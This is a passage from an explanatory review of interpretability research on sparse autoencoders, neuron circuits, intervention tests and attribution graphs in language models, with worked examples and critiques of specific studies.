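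Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature was active only alongside a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent represented both. The other two latents were unaffected. Absorption can therefore occur even when every feature is a rare, clean direction, the situation SAEs are designed for.

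They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size of the SAE or the strength of the penalty did not remove it. No SAE's first-letter latents performed as well as the probe. These latents tended to miss many words in SAEs that used few latents per token, and to give more false alarms in SAEs that used more.

The explanation "words starting with S" would therefore be nearly true of the main latent, and the exceptions would look arbitrary. A test on a moderate number of texts would probably not include "short". This matters most if someone wants to use a latent as an alarm, for example for deceptive text, because the latent could fail to activate in exactly the cases where the SAE has a more specific one. The explanation of the second latent, "the word 'short'", would also be true, but it would leave out that this latent also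 gives the model information about how the word begins.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pair of latents in Gemma-2-9B while testing DECODE, their software for checking explanations. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other was active only on "state". An expert who compared the activating texts concluded that the first covered every "sta" word except "state". Each latent's explanation matched its own texts, so the expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two.

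Such pairs were rare in this SAE. Three experts each sorted some of its 16,384 latents, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. The resulting counts for this category were only 57, 18 and 42 latents. These counts probably underestimate absorption, because by default the software proposes only pairs with fairly similar decoder directions (a cosine above 0.40), and a latent can absorb a feature while pointing mostly elsewhere, as the "short" latent did. A much larger group, 43% to 46% of latents depending on the expert, were active on texts with no coherent pattern. The classifier was unreliable for individual latents, but all three experts agreed that these incoherent latents were the main failure.

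SAEs can also spread one role over several latents. Zhang and Wang call this sharding, and describe two latents in an SAE of Pythia-160M. One is active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active on 316 and 57 tokens, with only seven in common. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was normally active, the logit of the word "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 for one and 0.61 for the other. Explanations based on when latents are active would describe these two as different, although their effects are similar.

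### The case for returning to neurons

Given these problems, SAEs are worth using only if they do better than neurons. Many researchers have assumed that they do, partly because computations seemed to involve far fewer latents than neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair to neurons.

Their main test is a standard benchmark on subject-verb agreement. Each example pairs the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", with a version that changes the subject's number, "The parent". The model should prefer "are" after the first and "is" after the second. The benchmark has four sentence patterns of varying difficulty. In the hardest, other words come between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

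The researchers look for a circuit, here a small set of units that is enough to produce the right preference. They use 300 pairs of sentences per pattern to estimate how much each unit matters, keep the *k* units with the highest estimates, and set all the others to their average activation. They then measure on 40 new pairs how much of the preference survives. If *m* is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, then:

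circuit faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with all units ablated) / (*m* of the intact model − *m* with all units ablated)

For example, if *m* is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every unit ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. They also run the opposite test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the preference disappears, the circuit is complete, meaning that the remaining units can't produce the preference on their own.

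In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of SAE latents with the same faithfulness were no smaller. Two changes in method account for this.

Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP block's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues call the neurons a privileged basis because the nonlinear function encourages features to align with them rather than with the output entries. A single neuron's activation also slightly changes almost every entry of the output vector, so preserving the effect of one important neuron can require keeping hundreds of output entries.

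The other change is to the estimate of a unit's importance. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers use gradients, which measure how much *m* would change if a unit's activation changed slightly. The estimate for a neuron is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient. Because the model is nonlinear, the gradient at one point can be misleading, so the usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. This is slow, and the result is noisy in deep models.

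Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which runs the model normally on a sentence and then computes the gradient while treating certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scale by which the model normalises its vectors. This makes the model nearly linear around that sentence, so one gradient is enough. The exception is the gating in newer MLP blocks, where the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If these are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its own gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, or 12 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so that the contributions add up to the product.

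With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits, and RelP eliminated this difference. RelP's approximation is used only to choose the neurons, and the final test runs on the original model, so the result is not circular. RelP may not be the best method for every task. On a separate benchmark for finding circuits among whole attention heads and MLP blocks, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of an older and simpler gradient method.

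Neurons still gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues estimated importance from single sentences instead of matched pairs, and when they set ablated neurons to zero instead of their average. In two Gemma models, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output circuits and close in size to SAE circuits. The team also traced the neurons Llama uses to find a state's capital. They suggest that newer model designs may favour this kind of sparsity, so older models such as GPT-2 XL might show it less clearly.

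The figure of 200 counts the same neuron separately at each token position. It also leaves out the attention heads, which keep running as usual and do part of the computation, because the test ablates only neurons. The researchers chose the circuit for one narrow grammatical task with sentences built from templates. They add that reasonably comprehensive circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

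### Few neurons, but not necessarily single meanings

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but not that each neuron represents only one concept. In the two-neuron example, a task that depends only on months has a circuit of one neuron, and that neuron is also active for tennis.

The benchmark would not reveal this, because its sentences are about parents, secretaries and athletes, and most of the other things that activate a polysemantic neuron never come up. Within these sentences, the neuron behaves as if it had a single meaning, and ablating everything else to its average on similar sentences does not change that. Features are rare, so a typical input involves only a few of them, which is the condition under which superposition works well. We would therefore expect small circuits on a narrow task even in a model whose neurons are thoroughly mixed.

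Some of Arora and colleagues' examples are mixed neurons. The most important one at the last noun before the verb is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Most of these words are singular, but the neuron clearly distinguishes languages as well as number. Another neuron is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A researcher who knows that such a neuron belongs to the circuit knows where to look, but still has to work out which of its meanings is relevant.

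Zhang and Wang raise this objection against neurons in general. They argue that if several concepts share a neuron, we can't tell which concept was responsible for an output just by knowing that the neuron contributed to it. They think SAEs are better suited in principle because researchers can choose the number of latents and train them to represent separate concepts. But their results show that existing SAEs are far from this ideal. In one test, a language model used only a latent's explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the latents that contribute most to the total activation and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with about 17% by guessing. The difference between the two groups is small, but ideally the latents that contribute most would be the clearest.

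Arora and colleagues reply, in effect, that SAEs add reconstruction errors, absorption and extra training for uncertain benefits. They recommend getting as much as possible from neurons first, and including neurons as a baseline whenever someone proposes a new kind of dictionary. This seems reasonable, since neurons need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. But Arora and colleagues' benchmark measures how many units a computation needs, while Zhang and Wang are concerned with whether anyone can tell what an active unit stands for, so both sides could be right.

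On the second question, the existing evidence still favours latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Arora and colleagues also used, Paulo and colleagues' explanations did well on detection for latents but barely beat chance for neurons. However, that comparison used all kinds of text, and explanations of a neuron might do much better if they only had to cover its behaviour in one circuit. A fairer test would compare a neuron circuit and an SAE circuit that are equally faithful on the same task, measuring how well the explanations of each predict activations on new sentences, both within the task and outside it.

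## From when a neuron fires to what it does

An explainer could correctly label a neuron "active on full stops" without showing what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, the neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Changing its activation might show which, but reading more texts would not, because the neuron would be active on every full stop in either case. If the neuron prepares a capital letter, setting it to zero after a full stop should make "the" more likely relative to "The". If it counts sentences, the next word should stay about the same, but the model might write too many sentences when a prompt asks for exactly three.

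Setting the neuron to zero might also change nothing. The neuron would then encode that a sentence has ended, but the model might not be using that information. A neuron encodes information if someone could work it out from the neuron's activation, and the model uses the information if changing the activation changes the output accordingly. Encoding is enough for a monitor that raises an alarm when a model reads about explosives, but someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing a neuron needs one that the model uses.

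### Swapping the neurons behind a concept

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the concepts named in GPT-4's explanations. They illustrated their method with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year, but used different prompts in their experiments. They chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 of the explanations, or 27%, and wrote two kinds of prompt for each. The table gives one prompt per concept and the answer the model should produce.

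| Concept | Share of explanations | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also | played |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
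| Plurals | 0.1% | The cats ran away because | they |

For each kind of prompt, they made versions with at least 30 different words in the key position, checked that GPT-2 XL completed them correctly, and paired them at random to make 256 tests. In each test, they performed an interchange intervention: they ran the model on one prompt but replaced the activations of a group of neurons with those from the other. For example, with prompts about Canada and France, the intervention would succeed if the model answered "Paris" to the prompt about Canada.

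The result depends on which neurons the researchers swap. They ranked the neurons in three ways and measured interchange intervention accuracy for the top *K*%, with *K* between 1 and 100. One ranking was random. Another favored neurons with high-scoring GPT-4 explanations about the concept. The third didn't use the explanations, and favored neurons that were active on the concept's words and inactive on the other words in the test prompts.

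On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as editing neurons chosen at random. Using the explanations was better than choosing at random only for numbers. Choosing neurons by their simple correlation with the concept's words worked far better than using the explanations on every task.

Swapping all the neurons changed the answers on every task, and the effect was especially strong in the first layer. The 20% of that layer's neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still 1,280 of 6,400 neurons. In the middle and later layers, swaps had an effect only when they covered several consecutive layers. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as the explanation predicted.

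Like GPT-4's explanations, the correlation ranking uses only information about when a neuron is active. It still succeeded, so activity does help to find the neurons that matter, at least in groups. GPT-4's explanations may have failed partly because they were wrong about when the neurons were active. The same researchers had found that even the best-scoring explanations missed half of the texts that activated the neurons they described. But the correlation ranking had an advantage, because the researchers calculated it from the test prompts, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from unrelated texts.

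Some concepts also had too few matching explanations. Only 0.1% of explanations are about plurals, or about six neurons per layer on average, so most of the neurons in a selection of 64 (1% of a layer) would have other explanations. Numbers had the most matching explanations, which may partly explain why they did better. It can't be the whole reason, since explanations about verbs were also common and did no better than chance.

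The test also counts only complete changes of answer, which makes the failure of single neurons less surprising. Suppose "Ottawa" leads "Paris" by 4 logits, and swapping a whole layer moves this difference by 8, so that "Paris" leads by 4. Swapping a neuron that supplies 1% of the layer's effect would move the difference by only 0.08, so the model would still answer "Ottawa" and the test would record a failure.

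### The ablation score

OpenAI had also considered effects on the output, when Bills and colleagues checked the correlation by putting simulated activations into the model. Atkinson and Feucht call the resulting ablation score the gold standard among the team's scores and give its formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[*D*(*m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)), *m*(*x*))] / E[*D*(*m*(*x*, *n* = *μ*), *m*(*x*))]

Here *m*(*x*) stands for the model's next-token probabilities on the text *x*. In the numerator, the researchers replace the activations of neuron *n* with the simulated ones, *s*(*x*). In the denominator, they replace them with the neuron's average activation, *μ*, at every token. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the tokens of the text. The divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. E is the average over texts.

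Suppose replacing a neuron's activations with their average changes the model's predictions by 0.010 on this measure, and replacing them with the simulated activations changes the predictions by 0.004. The score is then 1 − 0.004 / 0.010 = 0.6. A perfect simulation would score 1, and one no better than the average would score 0. A simulation that changed the predictions more than the average did would have a negative score.

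Unlike the correlation, this score gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions more. If a simulator is wrong about a neuron only on tokens where the neuron hardly affects the predictions, the correlation may fall a lot while the ablation score stays high. The scores also differ for the invented neuron B, which was active on "not" but had output weights close to zero. Its label could have a perfect correlation, but its ablation score would be meaningless because the numerator and denominator would both be close to zero. The near-zero denominator would show that the neuron has almost no effect.

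The team mostly used the correlation because the ablation score takes much more computing. Once someone has recorded a neuron's activations, comparing them with simulated ones takes almost no computing. The ablation score requires at least two more runs of the subject model for every text and every neuron, one with the simulated activations and one with the average. Even with only ten texts per neuron, GPT-2 XL would require about six million runs.

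But even with unlimited computing, the ablation score would test only how well an explanation predicts when the neuron is active. The simulator makes that prediction, and the model itself computes the effects. The explanation "active on full stops" could get a perfect score whether the neuron helped the model start the next word with a capital letter or count sentences, and the score wouldn't show which.

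### Describing what a unit promotes

To describe a unit's role, an explainer needs information about the unit's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of supplying it. They studied neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and SAE latents in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2B and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

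Their cheaper method, VocabProj, treats the unit's output direction as if it were the final vector of the residual stream. For a neuron, this direction is its output weights, and for a latent it is the decoder direction. If *v* is the direction and *W*_U the unembedding matrix, then:

*w* = *W*_U LayerNorm(*v*)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. The list *w* has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and calculating it requires only one matrix multiplication and no texts. An explainer, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, is given the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description.

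VocabProj covers only the unit's direct effect on the output. The other method, TokenChange, also includes the unit's effect through later layers. The researchers ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then ran it again with the unit held at a high activation. They averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions and passages, ranked the tokens by that average, and gave the explainer the top 20 and bottom 20.

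For the full-stop neuron, VocabProj would probably give a useful answer if the neuron helps the model capitalize the next word. The list might begin with "The", "It" and "He", and the explainer could then write "promotes words that begin a sentence". If the neuron counts sentences, VocabProj might produce an arbitrary list, because the neuron would affect the output only through a later component that uses the count. TokenChange might do better, but only if the count affected the model's output in passages as short as 32 tokens.

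Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary ones, written from activating texts, in two tests. In the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro uses a description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. A sentence's activation is the highest activation on any of its tokens, and the description passes if the first five sentences have a higher average than the other five. In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think that", while the researchers hold the unit at several unusually high or low activations. They do the same with two other units chosen at random. Gemini then has to pick which of the three sets of continuations matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

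Each kind of description did better on its own side. For latents in Gemma's residual stream, descriptions from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. For latents in Gemma's MLP layers, the ordinary descriptions passed the input test 50.4% of the time, and VocabProj and TokenChange only 20.9% and 22.3%. (These figures are not as far below chance as they look. Latents are often inactive on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure.)

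Giving the explainer both kinds of information worked best overall. For the residual-stream latents, adding the TokenChange list to the activating texts raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57% to 67%. Information about outputs helps to predict inputs partly because units often promote words related to the ones that activate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that a longer description makes it more likely that at least one generated sentence contains an activating token, which would be a weakness of the test. On the input test for Llama's neurons, the combined descriptions did not beat Choi and colleagues' explanations, which passed 89.8% of the time. Choi and colleagues had chosen each explanation from many candidates for how well it predicted activations.

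The best descriptions of MLP units, including neurons, passed the output test 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for residual-stream latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the reason may be that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, so steering a single unit has less effect on the text. This line of work began with neurons, and even descriptions written to capture their effects matched those effects only moderately better than guesses.

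The researchers also read and compared both kinds of description for 100 of Gemma's latents whose descriptions passed both tests. In 41 cases, the two descriptions were similar. In 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 had no clear connection. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the team's blog post about the work, gives an example of different aspects that make sense together. One latent is most active on words like "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and it promotes "week", "day" and "year". It seems to be about events based on its inputs and about time based on its outputs. Together, they suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "election year". Another latent in the paper is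 active on texts about competition in business and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

In these examples, a reader would need the promoted words to learn the latent's role and the label to learn when that role applies. But 41% of the pairs were similar, so a label is often a fair guess at a latent's role. The share is probably lower among latents in general, since the sample left out any whose descriptions failed a test.

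Output descriptions can also help when there are no activating texts. Some latents are never active in the texts researchers have collected, and most pipelines discard these as dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents in Gemma and tried to activate them with sentences and word combinations based on their output descriptions. They succeeded for 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9.1% of the MLP ones. Most of the successful inputs were a beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token, which is so unlike ordinary writing that these latents may never matter in practice.

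Neither method can describe a unit whose effect has no natural expression in words, such as one that tracks position in the text. VocabProj also works poorly in early layers, whose output passes through many more layers before the unembedding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not separate what a unit promotes from what it suppresses, and they describe their output test as fairly noisy. That test deliberately uses strong activations, chosen to change the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount. It therefore shows what a unit can do to the output when strongly activated, which may differ from what it does at its usual activations.

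Paulo and colleagues found that several of their activation-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on interventions, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues note as a further reason to measure effects separately. If this holds generally, choosing the explanations with the best detection or fuzzing scores could lead to worse descriptions of what the units do. The correlations may be negative because units for particular words are easy to label but have effects that are hard to recognise in a text.

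From the start, more recent explainers can examine both when a latent fires and what it does. *Automating interpretability with agents* gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a latent's activating texts, along with tools for reading the tokens the latent promotes and for steering it. The experiments use latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, near the end of the model, where promoted tokens are easiest to interpret.

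### Very selective latents with small effects

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested whether a unit that is active on one concept and almost nothing else is important for that concept. It used GPT-2 Small and prompts like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. It is a small study by one independent researcher, and its main results need more caution than its summary suggests.

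Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on activations from 2,000 such prompts, taken at the last token, in the middle-to-late part of the model. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one latent was very active when that name was the answer and much less active when it was the repeated name. "The answer is Mary" would be an accurate label for such a latent, at least on these prompts.

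Removing a single latent reduced the model's preference for that latent's name by about 0.67 logits and hardly affected prompts about other names, so the latents have the kind of effect that their labels suggest. But the model normally prefers the right name by an average of 3.71 logits, so most of the preference remained. When Munigety removed the fifteen most selective latents together, the average fell only to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. He concludes that the model has redundant ways to find the answer.

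Of the fifteen latents Munigety removed, at least the ten most selective are each for a different name. A latent for "Tom" has little effect on a prompt whose answer is "Mary", so on any one prompt, Munigety may have removed only one latent that mattered. The model's lead of 3.7 logits makes the right name about 40 times as likely as the wrong one, so losing two-thirds of a logit would rarely change the answer. Accuracy would therefore probably have stayed high even without any redundancy. A better test would remove many latents for the same name.

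Munigety also compared each latent's selectivity with the effect of removing it. He measured selectivity by dividing the latent's average activation when its name was the answer by its average when the same name was the repeated one. This ratio was 321 for Sid's latent and 165 for Eve's, but removing them reduced the preference for their names by only 0.34 and 0.30 logits. Jane's latent had a ratio of 19, and removing it reduced the preference for her name by 1.16 logits. Over ten latents, the correlation between the ratio and the effect was −0.56.

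With only ten latents, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The correlation also depends on the three latents with the highest ratios; among the other seven, Munigety's figures give a positive correlation of about 0.49. A ratio can be very large just because its denominator is close to zero, so a high ratio need not mean much about the latent. The effects were also unstable. In another part of the study, removing Sid's latent on the original kind of prompt reduced the preference by 0.85 logits instead of 0.34. So the results don't establish that more selective latents matter less, but ranking these latents by selectivity would have put some of the least important ones first.

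In a more informative comparison from the same study, Munigety reworded the prompts to begin "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed". The ten latents were still strongly active when their names were the answer, with average activations between 27 and 44, compared with 28 to 52 before. Their labels therefore stayed accurate, but the average effect of removing one latent fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. If this is common, a correct description of what a unit does in one kind of text may not apply in another, even where the unit is just as active.

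These results come from one narrow task in a small model from 2019. The SAE was also small, and Munigety expects the exact numbers to differ with a larger one.

### Why removing a unit can understate its role

Redundancy is a general problem for ablation, whether or not Munigety's model had redundant pathways. Suppose neurons A and B are both active and together raise a logit by 2. The model could combine them in at least three ways. The table shows how far the logit would fall if someone removed A, B or both.

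| How the model combines A and B | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them, with 1 from each | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Uses whichever is larger, with 2 from each | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds 2 only if both are active | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, A and B are redundant. Removing either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the third row, each neuron seems responsible for the whole effect. The effects of removing each neuron alone add up to the right total only in the first row. The same ambiguity applies to the transistors that Jonas and Kording disabled without stopping any of the games. Some may have had no function in the games, while others may have had a substitute.

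Later parts of a model can also partly cancel the effect of an ablation. Suppose neuron A directly raises a logit by 3, and a later neuron C lowers it by 1 whenever A is active. Ablating A also deactivates C, so the logit drops by only 2. Real models also contain components that oppose each other. When Munigety copied the output of single attention heads from one prompt into another with different names, one head in layer 9 was enough to restore the original preference, while one in layer 10 moved it in the opposite direction by about half as much.

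Ablation can also overstate a neuron's role. Setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, may give it a value that it never takes in normal use, and later layers may respond to the unusual value rather than to the missing information. Interchange interventions reduce this problem because every value comes from a real input, but redundancy can still hide a neuron's role. If A and B both carry the name of a country and the model uses either, swapping only A may not change the answer.

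Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and can make it less likely to write toxic text. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, by Yang and colleagues, measured how much each change in a neuron's activation moved the residual stream towards or away from a direction associated with toxicity. Only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity came from toxic neurons becoming less active, although a common explanation had been that DPO works by making the most toxic neurons less active. The rest came from several other groups of neurons, including some that pushed the model away from toxicity, though many individual neurons changed in ways that pushed it towards toxicity. Someone who looked only for neurons with the explanation "insults and slurs" would therefore have missed most of what the training did.

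Removing neurons in groups could address redundancy, but GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and many more groups of three or more, so nobody can test them all. Explanations might help narrow the search, because neurons with similar explanations may be able to substitute for one another. Huang and colleagues in effect tested this idea when they swapped groups of neurons with related explanations. For most concepts, the 2023 explanations were not accurate enough to pick out the right groups, and directly measuring which neurons responded to the concept worked much better.

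## Joining explained units into an account of one computation

Researchers can't test every combination of neurons, but they can estimate which units contributed to one output and which other units those contributions passed through. An attribution graph shows these estimates. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, units inside the model, and likely next tokens, and each edge has a number for how much one node contributed to another. If each unit has an explanation, researchers can then try to use the graph to work out how the model computed the output.

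In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs for an 18-layer model from the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent can contribute to the output of several MLP layers. Arora and colleagues, who had found small neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement, later built attribution graphs directly from neurons.

### How to build the graph

The neuron version has six steps:

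1. Choose an output to explain. Arora and colleagues use the sum of the model's five highest logits at the position where it answers. Call this sum *m*.
2. Run the model on the prompt, then use RelP, the method from their grammar experiments, to freeze the attention weights and the other nonlinear parts at the values they take there.
3. Compute how much each neuron contributed to *m*.
4. Discard the neurons that contributed less than 0.5% of *m*.
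5. Compute how much the remaining neurons contributed to each other.
6. Put neurons that seem to do the same job into a group, and name the group.

For step 3, if *a*ᵤ is the activation of neuron *u*, then:

attribution of *u* = *a*ᵤ × ∂*m*/∂*a*ᵤ

The second factor is the gradient. Step 5 uses the same idea, with a later neuron *t* in place of the output:

edge from *s* to *t* = *a*ₛ × ∂*a*ₜ/∂*a*ₛ

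For the edges, Arora and colleagues also block any influence that passes through other MLP layers on the way, so an edge counts only the direct effect of *s* on *t*. They then convert it into a share of the output:

flow from *s* to *t* = (edge from *s* to *t* / *a*ₜ) × attribution of *t*

Suppose a "Texas" neuron has an activation of 4 and an "Austin" neuron has an activation of 3. If each unit of the Austin neuron's activation adds 2 to *m*, its attribution is 6. If each unit of the Texas neuron's activation adds 0.6 to the Austin neuron's, the edge is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the Texas neuron supplied 80% of the Austin neuron's activation. The flow is 80% of 6, or 4.8. This 4.8 counts toward both neurons' attributions, so adding attributions across layers would count some of the output twice.

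### From Dallas to Austin

The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" has become a standard test for this method. A model could answer it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could give the same answer because it had memorised that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a question of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found that the model answers in two steps, first retrieving the state and then its capital. They had to interpret and group the latents by hand, which can take one to two hours for a single graph.

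Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons with high attributions. The researchers then read Choi and colleagues' descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 that seemed particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, which matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

| Group | Neurons | Notes on their descriptions |
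|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | One is for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | One is for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | One is mainly for Houston, the other for various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | All four contain the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | One is for words ending in "un" |

They tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

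They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions about different cities. For most questions, scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, which for Dallas would mean answering "Texas" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model looks up the capital in a separate step, since it can still produce the state when that step fails.

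### What the descriptions contributed

The researchers used the descriptions to narrow 257 neurons to 23 and as a guide to which ones belonged together. They did not use them in the tracing or the steering. The descriptions are useful here because a reader could not interpret a list of 257 numbered neurons. But the researchers already knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, and someone looking for neurons about Texas and capitals among 257 candidates is likely to find some. The match with Claude is therefore weaker evidence than if the descriptions alone had produced the six groups.

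The group names also add information that the descriptions don't contain. Someone who read "words ending in 'un'" without knowing the question would be unlikely to choose the name "say Austin", and a neuron mainly for Houston belongs under "Dallas" only because the prompt mentions Dallas. The descriptions of the "state" neurons looked as relevant as any, but steering those neurons did not change the answer.

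The account leaves out the 234 neurons that weren't selected by hand. Steering shows that five of the groups can change the answer, but testing whether the 23 selected neurons are enough to produce it would require ablating all the others and measuring circuit faithfulness. The researchers also chose a separate steering strength for each group, on a single prompt, which gave each group several chances to produce the expected change. Steering random groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons would show how often that change occurs by chance.

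The single-neuron result is stronger because it covers 50 questions and stays closer to the neuron's normal activations. It also contrasts with the tests on GPT-2 XL, where swapping a single neuron never changed the answer as its explanation predicted. The two studies used different models and interventions, and they also chose neurons differently. Huang and colleagues chose theirs by explanation or by activity, while Arora and colleagues took the neuron with the highest attribution in its group. That neuron's description, "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", makes the link to capitals clear, but a reader could not have predicted from it that the model would answer with the state instead.

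Descriptions helped much less with arithmetic. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. *Circuit Tracing* had reported latents that matter only when the sum ends in a particular digit, so they looked for neurons with the same property. For each neuron and digit, they calculated the probability that the neuron's attribution is higher on a random sum ending in that digit than on a random sum that does not. For every digit, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or above, where chance is 0.5. The same search found little for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, so searching through many neurons does not by itself explain the result.

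One neuron reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1, and its description is about the word "and" before lists. Another reached 0.990 for sums ending in 7, and its description is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents. Both years end in 7, but probably only someone already thinking about last digits would notice. The researchers found these neurons by testing a hypothesis from earlier work on 10,000 problems, and reading the descriptions would not have led them to that hypothesis.

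### Groups made from descriptions alone

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested how useful descriptions are without a human reader, using transcoder latents in Google's Gemma-2-2B. After each graph was traced and pruned, GPT-5 mini described each latent from five activating texts and the tokens the latent promotes. GPT-5 mini then sorted the descriptions into named groups, without information about the latents' layers, their positions in the prompt or the edges between them. A graph with 40 to 80 latents cost about five cents.

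This produced a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 two-step questions, half about US states and half about countries. Of the other three graphs, two contained a suitable latent that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one contained none. Suppressing the middle-step group made the right answer less likely and doubling it made the right answer more likely, so the groups had plausible names and also affected the model's answers.

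However, GPT-5 mini also had the question and the model's three most likely answers, and it could presumably recall that Dallas is in Texas. It was instructed to take names only from the descriptions, but this other information may still have biased it toward finding the expected group. Shuffling the descriptions between latents would show how large this effect was.

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 other graphs. In one test, a language model had to pick which of ten descriptions belonged to a given group. It was right 83% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, 67% for human groups and 22% for random ones. This test favours groups made by comparing descriptions. When the language model had to pick activating texts instead, it scored 82% for both automatic and human groups.

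In a search without a known answer, the researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 choose the ten most interesting, and found two of them worth reporting. In one, the model predicted "Fork" after "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Several groups in the graph were about rivers, although the text does not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may already have been preparing to name the river when it predicted "Fork". They treat this as a hypothesis for others to test, which seems right. On arithmetic, as with the neurons, their labels were too coarse to capture the structure other researchers had found.

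### Groups made from the graph

The opposite approach is to group neurons by what they do in the graph and then describe the groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process this way, again with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

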